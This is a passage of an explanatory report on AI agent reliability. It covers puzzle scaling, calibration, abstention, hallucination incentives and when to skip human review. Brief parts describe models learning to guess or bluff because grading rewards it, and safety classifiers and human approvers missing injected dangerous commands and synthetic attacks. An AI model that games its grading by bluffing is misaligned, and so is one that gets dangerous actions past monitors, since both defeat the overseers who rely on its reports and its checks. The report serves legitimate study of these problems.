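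Dai and Fan suspect that the ability to count rows of the letter a also matters in long projects, where an agent has to keep track of something that changes at every step and that no single passage records. Across 24 models, counting capacity had a correlation of 0.74 with METR's time horizon after they controlled for general capability. This was the strongest positive correlation in a search of 66 benchmarks, and it remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. However, it is unclear whether counting capacity helps predict a new model's time horizon, because the margin of error for the estimated improvement in prediction included zero. Dai and Fan also say they have not shown that an agent needs to count well to do long tasks.

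### Puzzles of growing size

The best-known challenge to reasoning models uses puzzles whose size researchers can increase without changing the rules. Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four of them:

- Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checker jumping, in which two groups of checkers on a line must change places.
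- River crossing, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.
- Blocks world, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The researchers compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on and off. They also compared two DeepSeek models, R1, which had reasoning training, and V3, which did not. R1 and V3 share a base model, so the second comparison comes close to isolating the effect of reasoning training, but their training also differed in other ways.

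| Size of puzzle | Result |
|---|---|
| Small | Models without reasoning did as well or better, and wrote fewer tokens |
| Medium | Reasoning models did better, and their lead grew with size |
| Large | Both kinds of model fell to zero, but reasoning models did so at a larger size |

The results for medium puzzles support the premise about hard tasks. On small puzzles, however, reasoning didn't improve performance and sometimes made it worse, which is evidence against the premise about simple tasks.

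The length of the solutions helps explain the collapse on large puzzles. The shortest solution to a Tower of Hanoi with n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. The next table applies the compounding rule for long tasks, assuming that the model has a fixed chance of getting each move right and can't correct mistakes.

| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99.9% per move | Solved at 99.99% per move |
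|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0% | 4% |

A model that knows the method perfectly and has the same chance of error on every move would still go from near-certain success to near-certain failure as the puzzle grows by a few disks. Cutting that chance to a tenth would delay the collapse by only about three disks. The later collapse of the reasoning models is therefore to be expected if reasoning made each move more accurate. The collapse does not show that they stopped reasoning properly on large puzzles.

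### Replies to the puzzle study

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the test does not separate limits on reasoning from limits on output. A model has to list every move within a limited number of tokens. At ten tokens a move, 10 disks need about 10,000 tokens and 15 disks about 330,000, so an allowance of 64,000 would be enough for 12 disks but not 13. The objection is therefore convincing for the largest towers but much weaker for towers of eight or ten disks.

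Another objection is that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three people. Counting a model's failure on such a puzzle as an error is a mistake in the test, so those results should be ignored.

Neither objection covers every failure. Shojaee and colleagues also report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, few enough to fit easily into any answer. The contrast supports another point in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, that the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. It also fits the finding of McCoy and colleagues that models do better on familiar material, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses.

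Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) tested both objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Given only solvable river crossings, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages so that the output limit constrained them less. The original result therefore held in part for the Tower of Hanoi but not for large river crossings.

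The ban on tools also matters. The method for the Tower of Hanoi takes only a few lines of code. To move n disks, the program moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. A model that writes and runs this program will solve any tower small enough for the computer to finish. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* recommends accepting answers in several forms, to separate knowledge of a method from the ability to carry it out. Accepting several forms is fairer for an agent with a programming tool, but requiring a list of moves is a better test when a program cannot take the steps for the agent.

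The models in the puzzle study date from early 2025, and later ones can carry out much longer sequences of steps, as GPT-5 did in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment. Three of the models Dai and Fan tested could also follow chains of references and streams of updates several times longer than the rows they could count. As models improve, the collapse seems to come at longer sequences, at least when they can write down the state of the puzzle after each step.

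### Removing and adding steps in programming tasks

Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, varied the number of steps in a model's reasoning without changing the model. They gave 100 programming tasks to six reasoning models from late 2024 and the first half of 2025. The source benchmark labels 14 of the tasks as hard because most earlier models failed them and their solutions are long and need more than two software libraries. The other 86 are standard tasks, though they still require a programmer.

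The researchers took tasks that a model had solved and told it to use fewer steps. Cutting 10% to 30% of the steps often did no harm on standard tasks but clearly lowered success on hard ones. The models averaged about six steps per task, so this usually meant removing one or two. The result suggests that some reasoning steps on easier tasks are unnecessary. This is consistent with the results on small puzzles, where reasoning used more tokens and brought no advantage.

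They also took tasks that a model had failed and told it to think more deeply, with 10% to 100% more steps. This helped some models on some tasks, but success did not rise steadily with the number of steps. Part of the improvement may not come from the extra steps, because a model that solves a task in 30% of its attempts will often fail the first time and succeed the second time with the same instructions. A test of longer reasoning therefore needs a comparison with plain retries.

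Twenty-one human reviewers found that incomplete reasoning was the most common flaw, accounting for 44.5% of the problems they identified. In most of those cases, the model had overlooked unusual inputs, such as an empty list. More reasoning steps can correct this only if the model uses them to check how the program handles unusual inputs, rather than to recheck ordinary ones.

### When longer reasoning does harm

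Early reasoning models often worked far too long on trivial questions. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) reports that Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 13 solutions to the sum in the title. In most cases the researchers studied, the first solution was already correct. The extra work mostly wasted time and money, which is less serious than a wrong answer.

Rechecking lowers accuracy when a model replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Let a be the chance that the first answer is right, f the chance that rechecking fixes a wrong answer, and s the chance that it spoils a right one. The chance that the final answer is right is

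a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

Rechecking raises accuracy only if the first-answer accuracy, a, is below f / (f + s), where f is the share of wrong answers it fixes and s is the share of right answers it spoils. If it fixes half of the wrong answers and spoils 1% of the right ones, the break-even point is about 98%. Rechecking would then raise accuracy from 50% to 74.5% on a hard task, but lower it from 99% to 98.5% on a simple one.

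The premise about simple tasks therefore depends on how often a model changes a correct answer to a wrong one. If it never does, rechecking can only help. Otherwise, more checking makes the model less reliable once its first-answer accuracy is above a certain level, and accuracy is most likely to exceed that level on simple tasks.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. One group of questions requires a simple count but includes irrelevant details. In one example, someone has an apple and an orange, there is a 61% probability that the apple is of a particular variety, and the model has to say how many fruits there are (two). The longer Claude models reasoned, the more often such details distracted them. OpenAI's reasoning models were less easily distracted, but tended to apply a familiar solution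 when a question resembled a well-known problem.

The results show that longer reasoning can hurt on questions that any adult could answer. They do not show how often it hurts on ordinary requests, because the researchers designed these tasks to expose harm. The models' tendency to reuse familiar solutions matches the earlier results on famous puzzles that a small change had made trivial.

### Systematic and random errors

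Reasoning can also change the kind of errors a model makes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses the bias-variance decomposition, a standard statistical method, to separate systematic errors from random ones. Systematic errors recur in every run, while random errors appear only in some. In the paper, "incoherence" means the random share of the total error.

For a task with only two outcomes, right or wrong, the method reduces to simple algebra. If the model succeeds with probability p, its error rate is 1 − p, which splits into two parts:

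1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (1 − p)² is the systematic part and p(1 − p) is the random part. The random share is the sum of the random parts over all tasks, divided by the total error. It equals the chance that a second attempt succeeds after a first one has failed.

The next table applies this version of the calculation to examples from earlier sections.

| | Error rate | Random share |
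|---|---|---|
| Agent A (80% chance on every task) | 20% | 80% |
| Agent B (always fails the same 20% of tasks) | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench | 37.5% | 23% |
| Small mathematics model on MATH-500, before reasoning training | 35.5% | 33% |
| The same model after reasoning training | 22.5% | 19% |

*The Hot Mess of AI* reports experiments in which the random share was larger when already trained models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The last two rows of the table, where reasoning training reduced the random share, instead compare a model before and after training. Both results can hold, because training can make a model more consistent overall while its longest chains of reasoning remain its least consistent.

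The link with length does not prove that long reasoning causes random errors. A model may write more because it is uncertain, and its answers would then vary whatever the length. The paper's results on reasoning budgets suggest this explanation. Models became slightly more consistent when the researchers allowed more reasoning, but answers were much less consistent when chains ran long on their own. It may therefore be more useful to treat an unusually long chain as a warning sign than to try to prevent it.

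A larger random share can also accompany an improvement. On a single task, the random share equals the success rate, p, so if a model goes from always failing to succeeding nine times in ten, its random share rises from 0% to 90%. Anyone using the measure to judge reliability therefore also needs the error rate. Distinguishing random from systematic errors still helps in choosing a remedy, since running a task several times and combining the answers can reduce random errors but not systematic ones.

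### Effects by type of task

Together, the experiments support the premise about hard tasks up to a certain task size, and the premise about simple tasks for only some of those tasks. Reasoning helps most when a model can write down intermediate results and return to them. It does little when the model has misread an image or has to count identical items, and it can do harm when the first answer was almost certain to be right. Reasoning therefore narrows the gap on many text tasks, but the experiments give no reason to expect more reasoning alone to close it.

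| Type of task | Effect of reasoning | What the experiment compared |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary text questions about rules, symbols and sums | Large gain for Gemini 4 Carbon | Low and high effort (Kelly and colleagues) |
| Tracking objects through a series of swaps | Large gain in 12 of 13 models | Reasoning off and on (Dai and Fan) |
| Competition mathematics | Higher accuracy and more repeated successes | Before and after training (Chen and colleagues) |
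| Medium-sized puzzles | Clear gain | Reasoning off and on, and two related models (Shojaee and colleagues) |
| Hard programming tasks | Shorter reasoning lowers success | Number of steps (Xue and colleagues) |
| Standard programming tasks | Slightly shorter reasoning often does no harm | Number of steps (Xue and colleagues) |
| Elementary questions about images | Small gain | Low and high effort (Kelly and colleagues) |
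| Counting long rows of identical items | No change for the median model, large changes both ways for some | Reasoning off and on (Dai and Fan) |
| Very large puzzles without tools | None, because both kinds of model fail | Reasoning off and on, and two related models (Shojaee and colleagues) |
| Very small puzzles | None, or slight harm | Reasoning off and on, and two related models (Shojaee and colleagues) |
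| Simple questions with distracting details | Harm in some models | Shorter and longer reasoning (Gema and colleagues) |

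## Whether a model can tell when it will fail

If an agent fails 10% of its tasks but flags those tasks, it can pass them to a person and complete the rest alone. If it cannot flag them, a person has to check every task to find the failures.

In practice, an agent misses some of its failures and flags some of its successes. For example, an agent that fails 100 of 1,000 tasks might flag 80 of the failures and 50 of the successes.

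| | Failures | Successes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 850 | 870 |

A person now checks 130 tasks instead of 1,000. If they find and correct every failure in those 130, 20 failures remain among the 870 unchecked tasks, a rate of 2.3%. Someone who checked 130 tasks at random would find only about 13 failures, and would have to check about 800 tasks to find 80. In practice more than 20 failures would remain, because reviewers miss some errors.

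The same flag becomes less useful as failures get rarer. If the agent failed only 10 tasks in 1,000, and the same shares of failures and successes were flagged as before, 8 failures and 55 successes would be flagged. About seven in eight flags would be false alarms, and people might stop taking them seriously.

### Calibration and discrimination

When Agents A and B stated 80% confidence for every task, they were perfectly calibrated, but their confidence did not distinguish the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Similarly, if a model states 90% confidence on each of 1,000 tasks and succeeds on 900, nobody can tell from its confidence which 100 to check.

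A model can be badly calibrated and still have perfect discrimination. If its stated confidence is 99% on every task it gets right and 98% on every task it fails, its confidence is far too high on the failures. But a person who checks every answer below 98.5% will find every failure.

A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for the model that always outputs 90% and 1 for the model that outputs 99% on successes and 98% on failures. It is about 0.87 for the flag in the worked example.

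Poor calibration is easier to correct than poor discrimination. If a model is right 83% of the time when it reports 98% confidence, an operator can read 98% as 83%. But this adjustment can't distinguish a task the model will get right from one it will get wrong if both have the same score.

### The argument that grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why models hallucinate, or make plausible but false statements, when they should admit that they don't know. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

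Their argument has four premises:

1. Models lack some facts after their first stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, the theory predicts false answers about at least 20% of them.
2. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".
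3. On such a test, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing is therefore the best policy whenever p is above zero.
4. Developers optimise their models for these tests.

Models therefore learn to guess. The first premise, which applies to models before any further training, extends an earlier result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A system that answered only from a fixed list of known facts, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

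The second premise is well supported, since nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined use right-or-wrong grading. The third is simple arithmetic. The fourth is harder to establish. They compare models to students who bluff in exams, and cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. That finding shows later training can damage calibration, but not that test scores were the reason.

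The argument applies more directly to reasoning training, which often uses the same grading as a reward. A chain of thought that ended in "I don't know" would get a reward of 0, like a wrong answer, and training would make both less likely. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) also argues that this kind of reward discourages models from admitting failure. However, the pressure comes only from problems the model sometimes solves, because a group of chains that all fail gives no training signal.

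### When answering pays

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the deduction in the instructions. For a chosen threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points if it answers. Answering pays when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives

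p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

The two terms in pt cancel, which leaves p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold. The next table gives the expected score for an answer with an 80% chance of being right.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

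(The paper lists a cost of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

Deducting points for wrong answers can change which model ranks first. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and its net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, and its other published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 whenever the deduction for a wrong answer is more than about half a point.

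### Objections to the argument

Deducting points for wrong answers gives a model a reason to decline when it is unsure, but doesn't help it recognize when it is likely to be wrong. This mattered in an experiment reported in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The model received a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction for a wrong answer. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right. At that accuracy, answering every question earns the same average reward as declining every question if the deduction is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34 points.

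With a quarter of that deduction, the model should have declined problems it had less than a 37% chance of solving. It declined only 1% to 3% of all problems and answered most of those below the limit. With four times the original deduction, it should have declined problems below about 90%, but it also declined some that it had solved in every attempt before training. The deduction mostly changed the model's overall tendency to answer. A larger model may learn finer distinctions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering accuracy, particularly in larger models.

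Another objection is that guessing does little harm if the model labels its guesses. A model that answers with a stated confidence of 20% gives its user a possible answer and a warning. Right-or-wrong grading neither rewards nor penalizes the warning. The argument about grading is therefore a better explanation of why models rarely decline to answer than of why their stated confidence is too high.

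Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too coarse. This scheme counts a slightly wrong date and a dangerous drug dose as equal errors, and it leaves out useful responses such as asking the user a question.

### False and unanswerable questions in reasoning models

Early evidence that reasoning models might hallucinate more came from the system card (a safety and performance report) that OpenAI (2025) published for o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. It included results from PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. According to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*, the hallucination rate on this test was 16% for the older o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini.

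These figures are for three models that are now old, and they cannot show that reasoning training caused the increase, because o1 had also had such training. o4-mini's smaller size probably explains part of its result. OpenAI attributes the result to smaller models having less knowledge of the world, in a passage of the system card that the software developer Simon Willison quotes.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison of models with and without reasoning. It uses 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions to which a model should not give a definite answer. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The main score is the share of such questions on which the model abstains, for instance by saying what information is missing.

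The two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were otherwise more accurate. But the average covers only two pairs of models, and both reasoning models learned by imitating written chains of thought, not through reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open family of models with a published version for each stage of training, provides better evidence about reinforcement learning. Its abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

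More reasoning did not reliably help either. When one of the reasoning models was allowed to reason for longer, it became more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of problems and fell on another. Results were mixed across o1's effort levels. A language model judged whether each response counted as abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences may be due to errors in its judgments.

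The models often expressed uncertainty in their chains of thought but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represented whether a problem was solvable but didn't express this in their answers. If so, part of the problem is that models don't use this information when they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain made both kinds of model abstain more often.

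Current reasoning models differ widely in how they handle questions they can't answer. Artificial Analysis defines a model's hallucination rate as its number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it didn't get right, which also includes partial answers and questions it left unanswered. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1's scores imply a rate of about 69%, since it didn't get 32 of every 100 questions right and gave wrong answers to about 22 of those. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20 on the version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test current in April 2026, which imply a rate of about 86%.

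Reasoning training therefore does not force a model to guess. But the rate alone is a poor measure of quality, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

### How well stated confidence predicts success

Asking a model for its confidence gives more encouraging results than waiting for it to decline a task. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration and discrimination.

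Higher accuracy does not fully explain this. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right 57% of the time and its ordinary counterpart 64%, but GLM-Z1 had the better AUROC, 0.72 compared with 0.64. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at different points and found that calibration improved steadily as it went on. Removing the parts where a model tried alternatives or backtracked made calibration worse. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included examples of this kind of reasoning, so at least part of the benefit comes from the written reasoning and does not require reasoning training.

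These results are compatible with *AbstentionBench*, because a model can give higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones and still rarely refuse to answer. Yoon and colleagues asked questions that had answers and told the models to rate their confidence, whereas *AbstentionBench* mostly tested whether models would object to a faulty question unprompted.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash could judge experts' confidence in statements about climate science. The model's overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3% as its reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens. This seems to contradict Yoon and colleagues, but the model was not judging how likely its own answer was to be right. The result is a warning about using reasoning models to weigh scientific evidence, and weaker evidence of whether they can flag their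 own failures.

More recent models show a similar benefit from reasoning, up to a point. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place or seen a particular object. It reports the Brier score itself rather than one minus the score, so lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. Part of the gain may reflect higher accuracy, which also lowers the Brier score.

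To separate the two, we can compare each score with that of a forecaster who is equally accurate but gives the same confidence, equal to that accuracy, for every question. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so a constant forecast would score 0.827 × 0.173, or 0.143. The model scored 0.103, so its confidence carried some information about which answers were right. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right 70.5% of the time. A constant forecast at that accuracy would score 0.208, but the volunteer scored 0.105. The volunteer was less accurate than the model, but their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better. This is only one person, and people may find it particularly easy to recognise questions about unknowable facts.

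Models also differ a lot in discrimination. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured it for 33 models on questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The AUROC was 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.765 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.649 for GPT-5.4. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, scored 0.793, so a more capable model does not necessarily give better warnings. All four scores are below the 0.87 that the flag scored in the worked example.

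When a model is highly confident in nearly every answer, its confidence ratings give an operator little help in finding the wrong ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions as an agent and then rated its confidence. Where the relevant evidence was buried, it gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%, and 22 of those 118 were wrong. Flagging every answer below 90% would have caught only four of the 26 wrong answers, with one false alarm. Claude Fable 5's confidence ratings varied more. As the GAIA results showed, reasoning does not guarantee that agents will give good warnings of their errors.

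How well a model can tell whether it will fail also depends on when it is asked. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence ratings before and after they solved a problem. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC was 0.50 before, no better than chance, and 0.79 after. The gain was smaller for factual recall, where working through a problem helps less. An agent may therefore be unable to tell in advance which tasks it will fail, and its confidence rating may be most useful after it finishes the work but before the work takes effect.

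### Irrelevant information in an economics exam

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested whether models notice when a problem has become harder for them. He wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer, and made a second version of each by adding a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not change the answer. He asked each version with and without a request for a full explanation.

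Thirty-eight models, including Qwen3.7 Max, GPT-5.5 and several Claude models, answered all four forms of every problem five times. This gave 45,402 responses that could be scored. A language model graded most of the answers, and a second one agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample.

The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points, and reasoning was associated with higher accuracy overall, but neither detectably reduced the drop caused by the passage.

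| Type of model | Without the passage | With the passage | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default (17 models) | 66.5% | 55.1% | −11.4 |
| Can reason, but not by default (16) | 54.9% | 42.1% | −12.8 |
| No reasoning mode (5) | 44.3% | 30.4% | −13.9 |

These differences in damage are well within the margin of error, so reasoning may still give modest protection. The groups also contain different models, and the experiment did not compare the same model with reasoning on and off.

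In separate requests, Akimitsu asked the models to rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The next table groups the results by the rating each model gave the original version.

| Model's rating | Without the passage | With the passage | Change in points | Never solved without the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% | −17.6 | 14.2% |
| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% | −14.3 | 12.8% |
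| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% | −10.2 | 20.4% |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% | −6.1 | 42.3% |

The ratings gave some warning of failure on the original problems, but only for the hardest ones. With the irrelevant passage added, accuracy was about the same in the other three quarters, so a low difficulty rating no longer meant the answer was more likely to be right. An operator who used the ratings to decide which answers to check would have skipped the problems on which the passage reduced accuracy most.

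The pattern is weaker than it appears in the raw figures. A model that never solves a problem cannot do worse when the problem gets harder, and such cases were three times as common in the hardest quarter as in the easiest. In the full data, the damage shrank by 1.8 points for each extra point of rated difficulty. Excluding problems that a model never solved reduced this to 1.4 points, which was only marginally significant. Excluding those a model solved less than half the time reduced it to 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

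The title's claim that models became more confident has even weaker support. On average, they rated the problems with the irrelevant passage 0.18 points easier than the originals, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the passage had no effect. The models also rated difficulty rather than their confidence in an answer. Because they rated the problems without solving them, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed their mistakes after answering, when confidence ratings tend to be more informative. All the problems were in microeconomics, and Akimitsu notes that the effect might differ in law, medicine or programming.

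## How reliable an agent must be to act without a check

If an agent cannot dependably flag its own failures, its operator has to decide whether a person should check its actions before they take effect. The success rate an agent needs to act without a check depends on how much work a check takes, how many errors it catches and how much damage an uncaught error does.

### The cost threshold

Suppose an agent makes an error in a share e of its actions, and each uncaught error costs L. Without review, the average cost per action is eL. With review, a person spends C on every action and catches a share c of the errors, so the average cost is C + e(1 − c)L. Unreviewed action is cheaper when

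eL < C + e(1 − c)L

Subtracting e(1 − c)L from both sides leaves ecL < C, so the condition is

e < C / (cL)

The next table applies this to a review that costs $5 and catches 90% of errors.

| Cost of an uncaught error | Error rate below which skipping review is cheaper | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | Any | Any |
| $20 | 27.8% | 72.2% |
| $100 | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| $1,000 | 0.56% | 99.44% |
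| $100,000 | 0.0056% | 99.9944% |

If an agent has a 5% error rate and each error costs $20, the expected cost per action is $1 without review and $5.10 with it. If each error costs $1,000, the expected cost is $50 without review and $10 with it.

Current agents meet some of these thresholds and miss others. IBTimes UK, citing OpenAI's figures, reported an all-attempts score for GPT-6.2 Astra on spreadsheet questions that implies an error rate between 7.5% and 37.5%. On those questions, the model would miss the $100 threshold and might miss the $20 one.

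The formula compares reviewed with unreviewed work but does not show whether the agent is worth using at all. In the $1,000 example, reviews and remaining errors still cost $10 per action. If the action is worth less than that, the operator should not give it to the agent.

### How many errors people catch

People may catch far fewer than 90% of errors when they approve actions one after another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers used a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one of the requested commands with a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

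The testers refused the dangerous commands 13.6% of the time. A classifier model that judges each command before it runs blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

When reviewers catch fewer errors, the error rate below which it makes sense to skip review is higher. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $1,000, that threshold is 0.56% when reviewers catch 90% of errors and 3.7% when they catch 13.6%. The threshold rises because each review prevents less loss, even though the agent is no safer. But clicking through a request takes only seconds, and if a review costs ten cents, even these inattentive reviewers are worth paying for when the error rate is above 0.07%.

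A person who approves commands after the classifier adds little protection. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16.

Anthropic, which sells the agent, ran the study. Testers in an artificial environment may be less careful than developers protecting their own data. The study measured clearly dangerous commands, not ordinary errors such as a wrong figure. A full comparison would include the disruption caused by blocking harmless commands.

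People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run individual commands. Plans may also deserve rejection more often, since most commands are routine. Still, the difference is a reason to focus a reviewer's limited attention on a few important decisions.

### What the formula leaves out

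The loss L is an average, and rare disasters can dominate it. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 errors cost $10 each and the other costs $1 million. The average loss is about $1,010, so with a $5 review that catches 90% of errors, the threshold error rate is about 0.55%. An operator who has seen 500 errors has a 61% chance of having seen no disaster, and in that case would estimate the loss at $10 and the threshold at 56%. Even a correct average is a poor guide for a small company that could not survive a single $1 million loss.

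An agent's irreversible actions need review beforehand, because a review the next morning comes too late to stop a payment to a fraudster or an email that exposes a customer's medical history. An operator can review reversible actions afterwards, in batches, with less effort. If an agent overwrites a file that has a backup, someone can find the error a week later and restore the file.

An agent's errors may also harm people other than its operator. If an error costs a company $20 and its customer $980, the company's error-rate threshold is 28%, but the threshold for the two together is 0.56%. A company that counts only its own costs will therefore skip reviews that its customers would want.

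Many copies of one model can also make the same error at once. Suppose a model takes 10,000 actions a day with a 0.5% error rate, and each error costs $1,000. If errors are independent, the model will make about 50 a day and rarely more than 70. If a shared flaw instead makes every action fail on one day in 200, the average is still 50 errors a day, but the day of the failure costs $10 million.

Shared errors also make one agent a weaker check on another. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Two agents that each fail on 1% of tasks would both fail on 0.01% if their errors were independent, but on 1% if they always failed on the same tasks. Multiplying their failure rates could therefore understate how often both fail by a factor of 100.

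### Targets in safety engineering

Established fields deal with rare disasters by setting stricter limits for worse failures. The best-known limit is the US Federal Aviation Administration's target, which Rabanser and colleagues give as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Certification practice applies this limit to each kind of catastrophic failure, such as the loss of all flight controls, though summaries often present it as a limit for the whole aircraft. An aircraft with 100 possible kinds of catastrophic failure, each exactly at the limit, could average one catastrophic failure every 10 million flight hours.

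IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. They apply to a safety function, meaning equipment that steps in when something else goes wrong, such as a valve that shuts off a boiler when the pressure gets too high. The standard treats functions that are rarely needed separately from those in frequent or continuous use. These are the bands usually quoted:

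| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when needed | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

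Rabanser and colleagues summarise level 4 as a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. That figure is the strictest end of the usual range for rarely needed functions. It isn't expressed per unit of time, so it can't be compared directly with aviation's hourly figure. For targets in a contract, the regulator's and the standard's own texts are the better source.

The check on an agent's actions is the closest equivalent of the boiler's valve. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, slightly too many even for level 1. In a separate test with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. A rate of 7% would fall within level 1, but Anthropic warns that it is not the miss rate on real traffic. A low miss rate alone would not qualify a system for a level,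 because the standard also sets requirements for how engineers design and build it.

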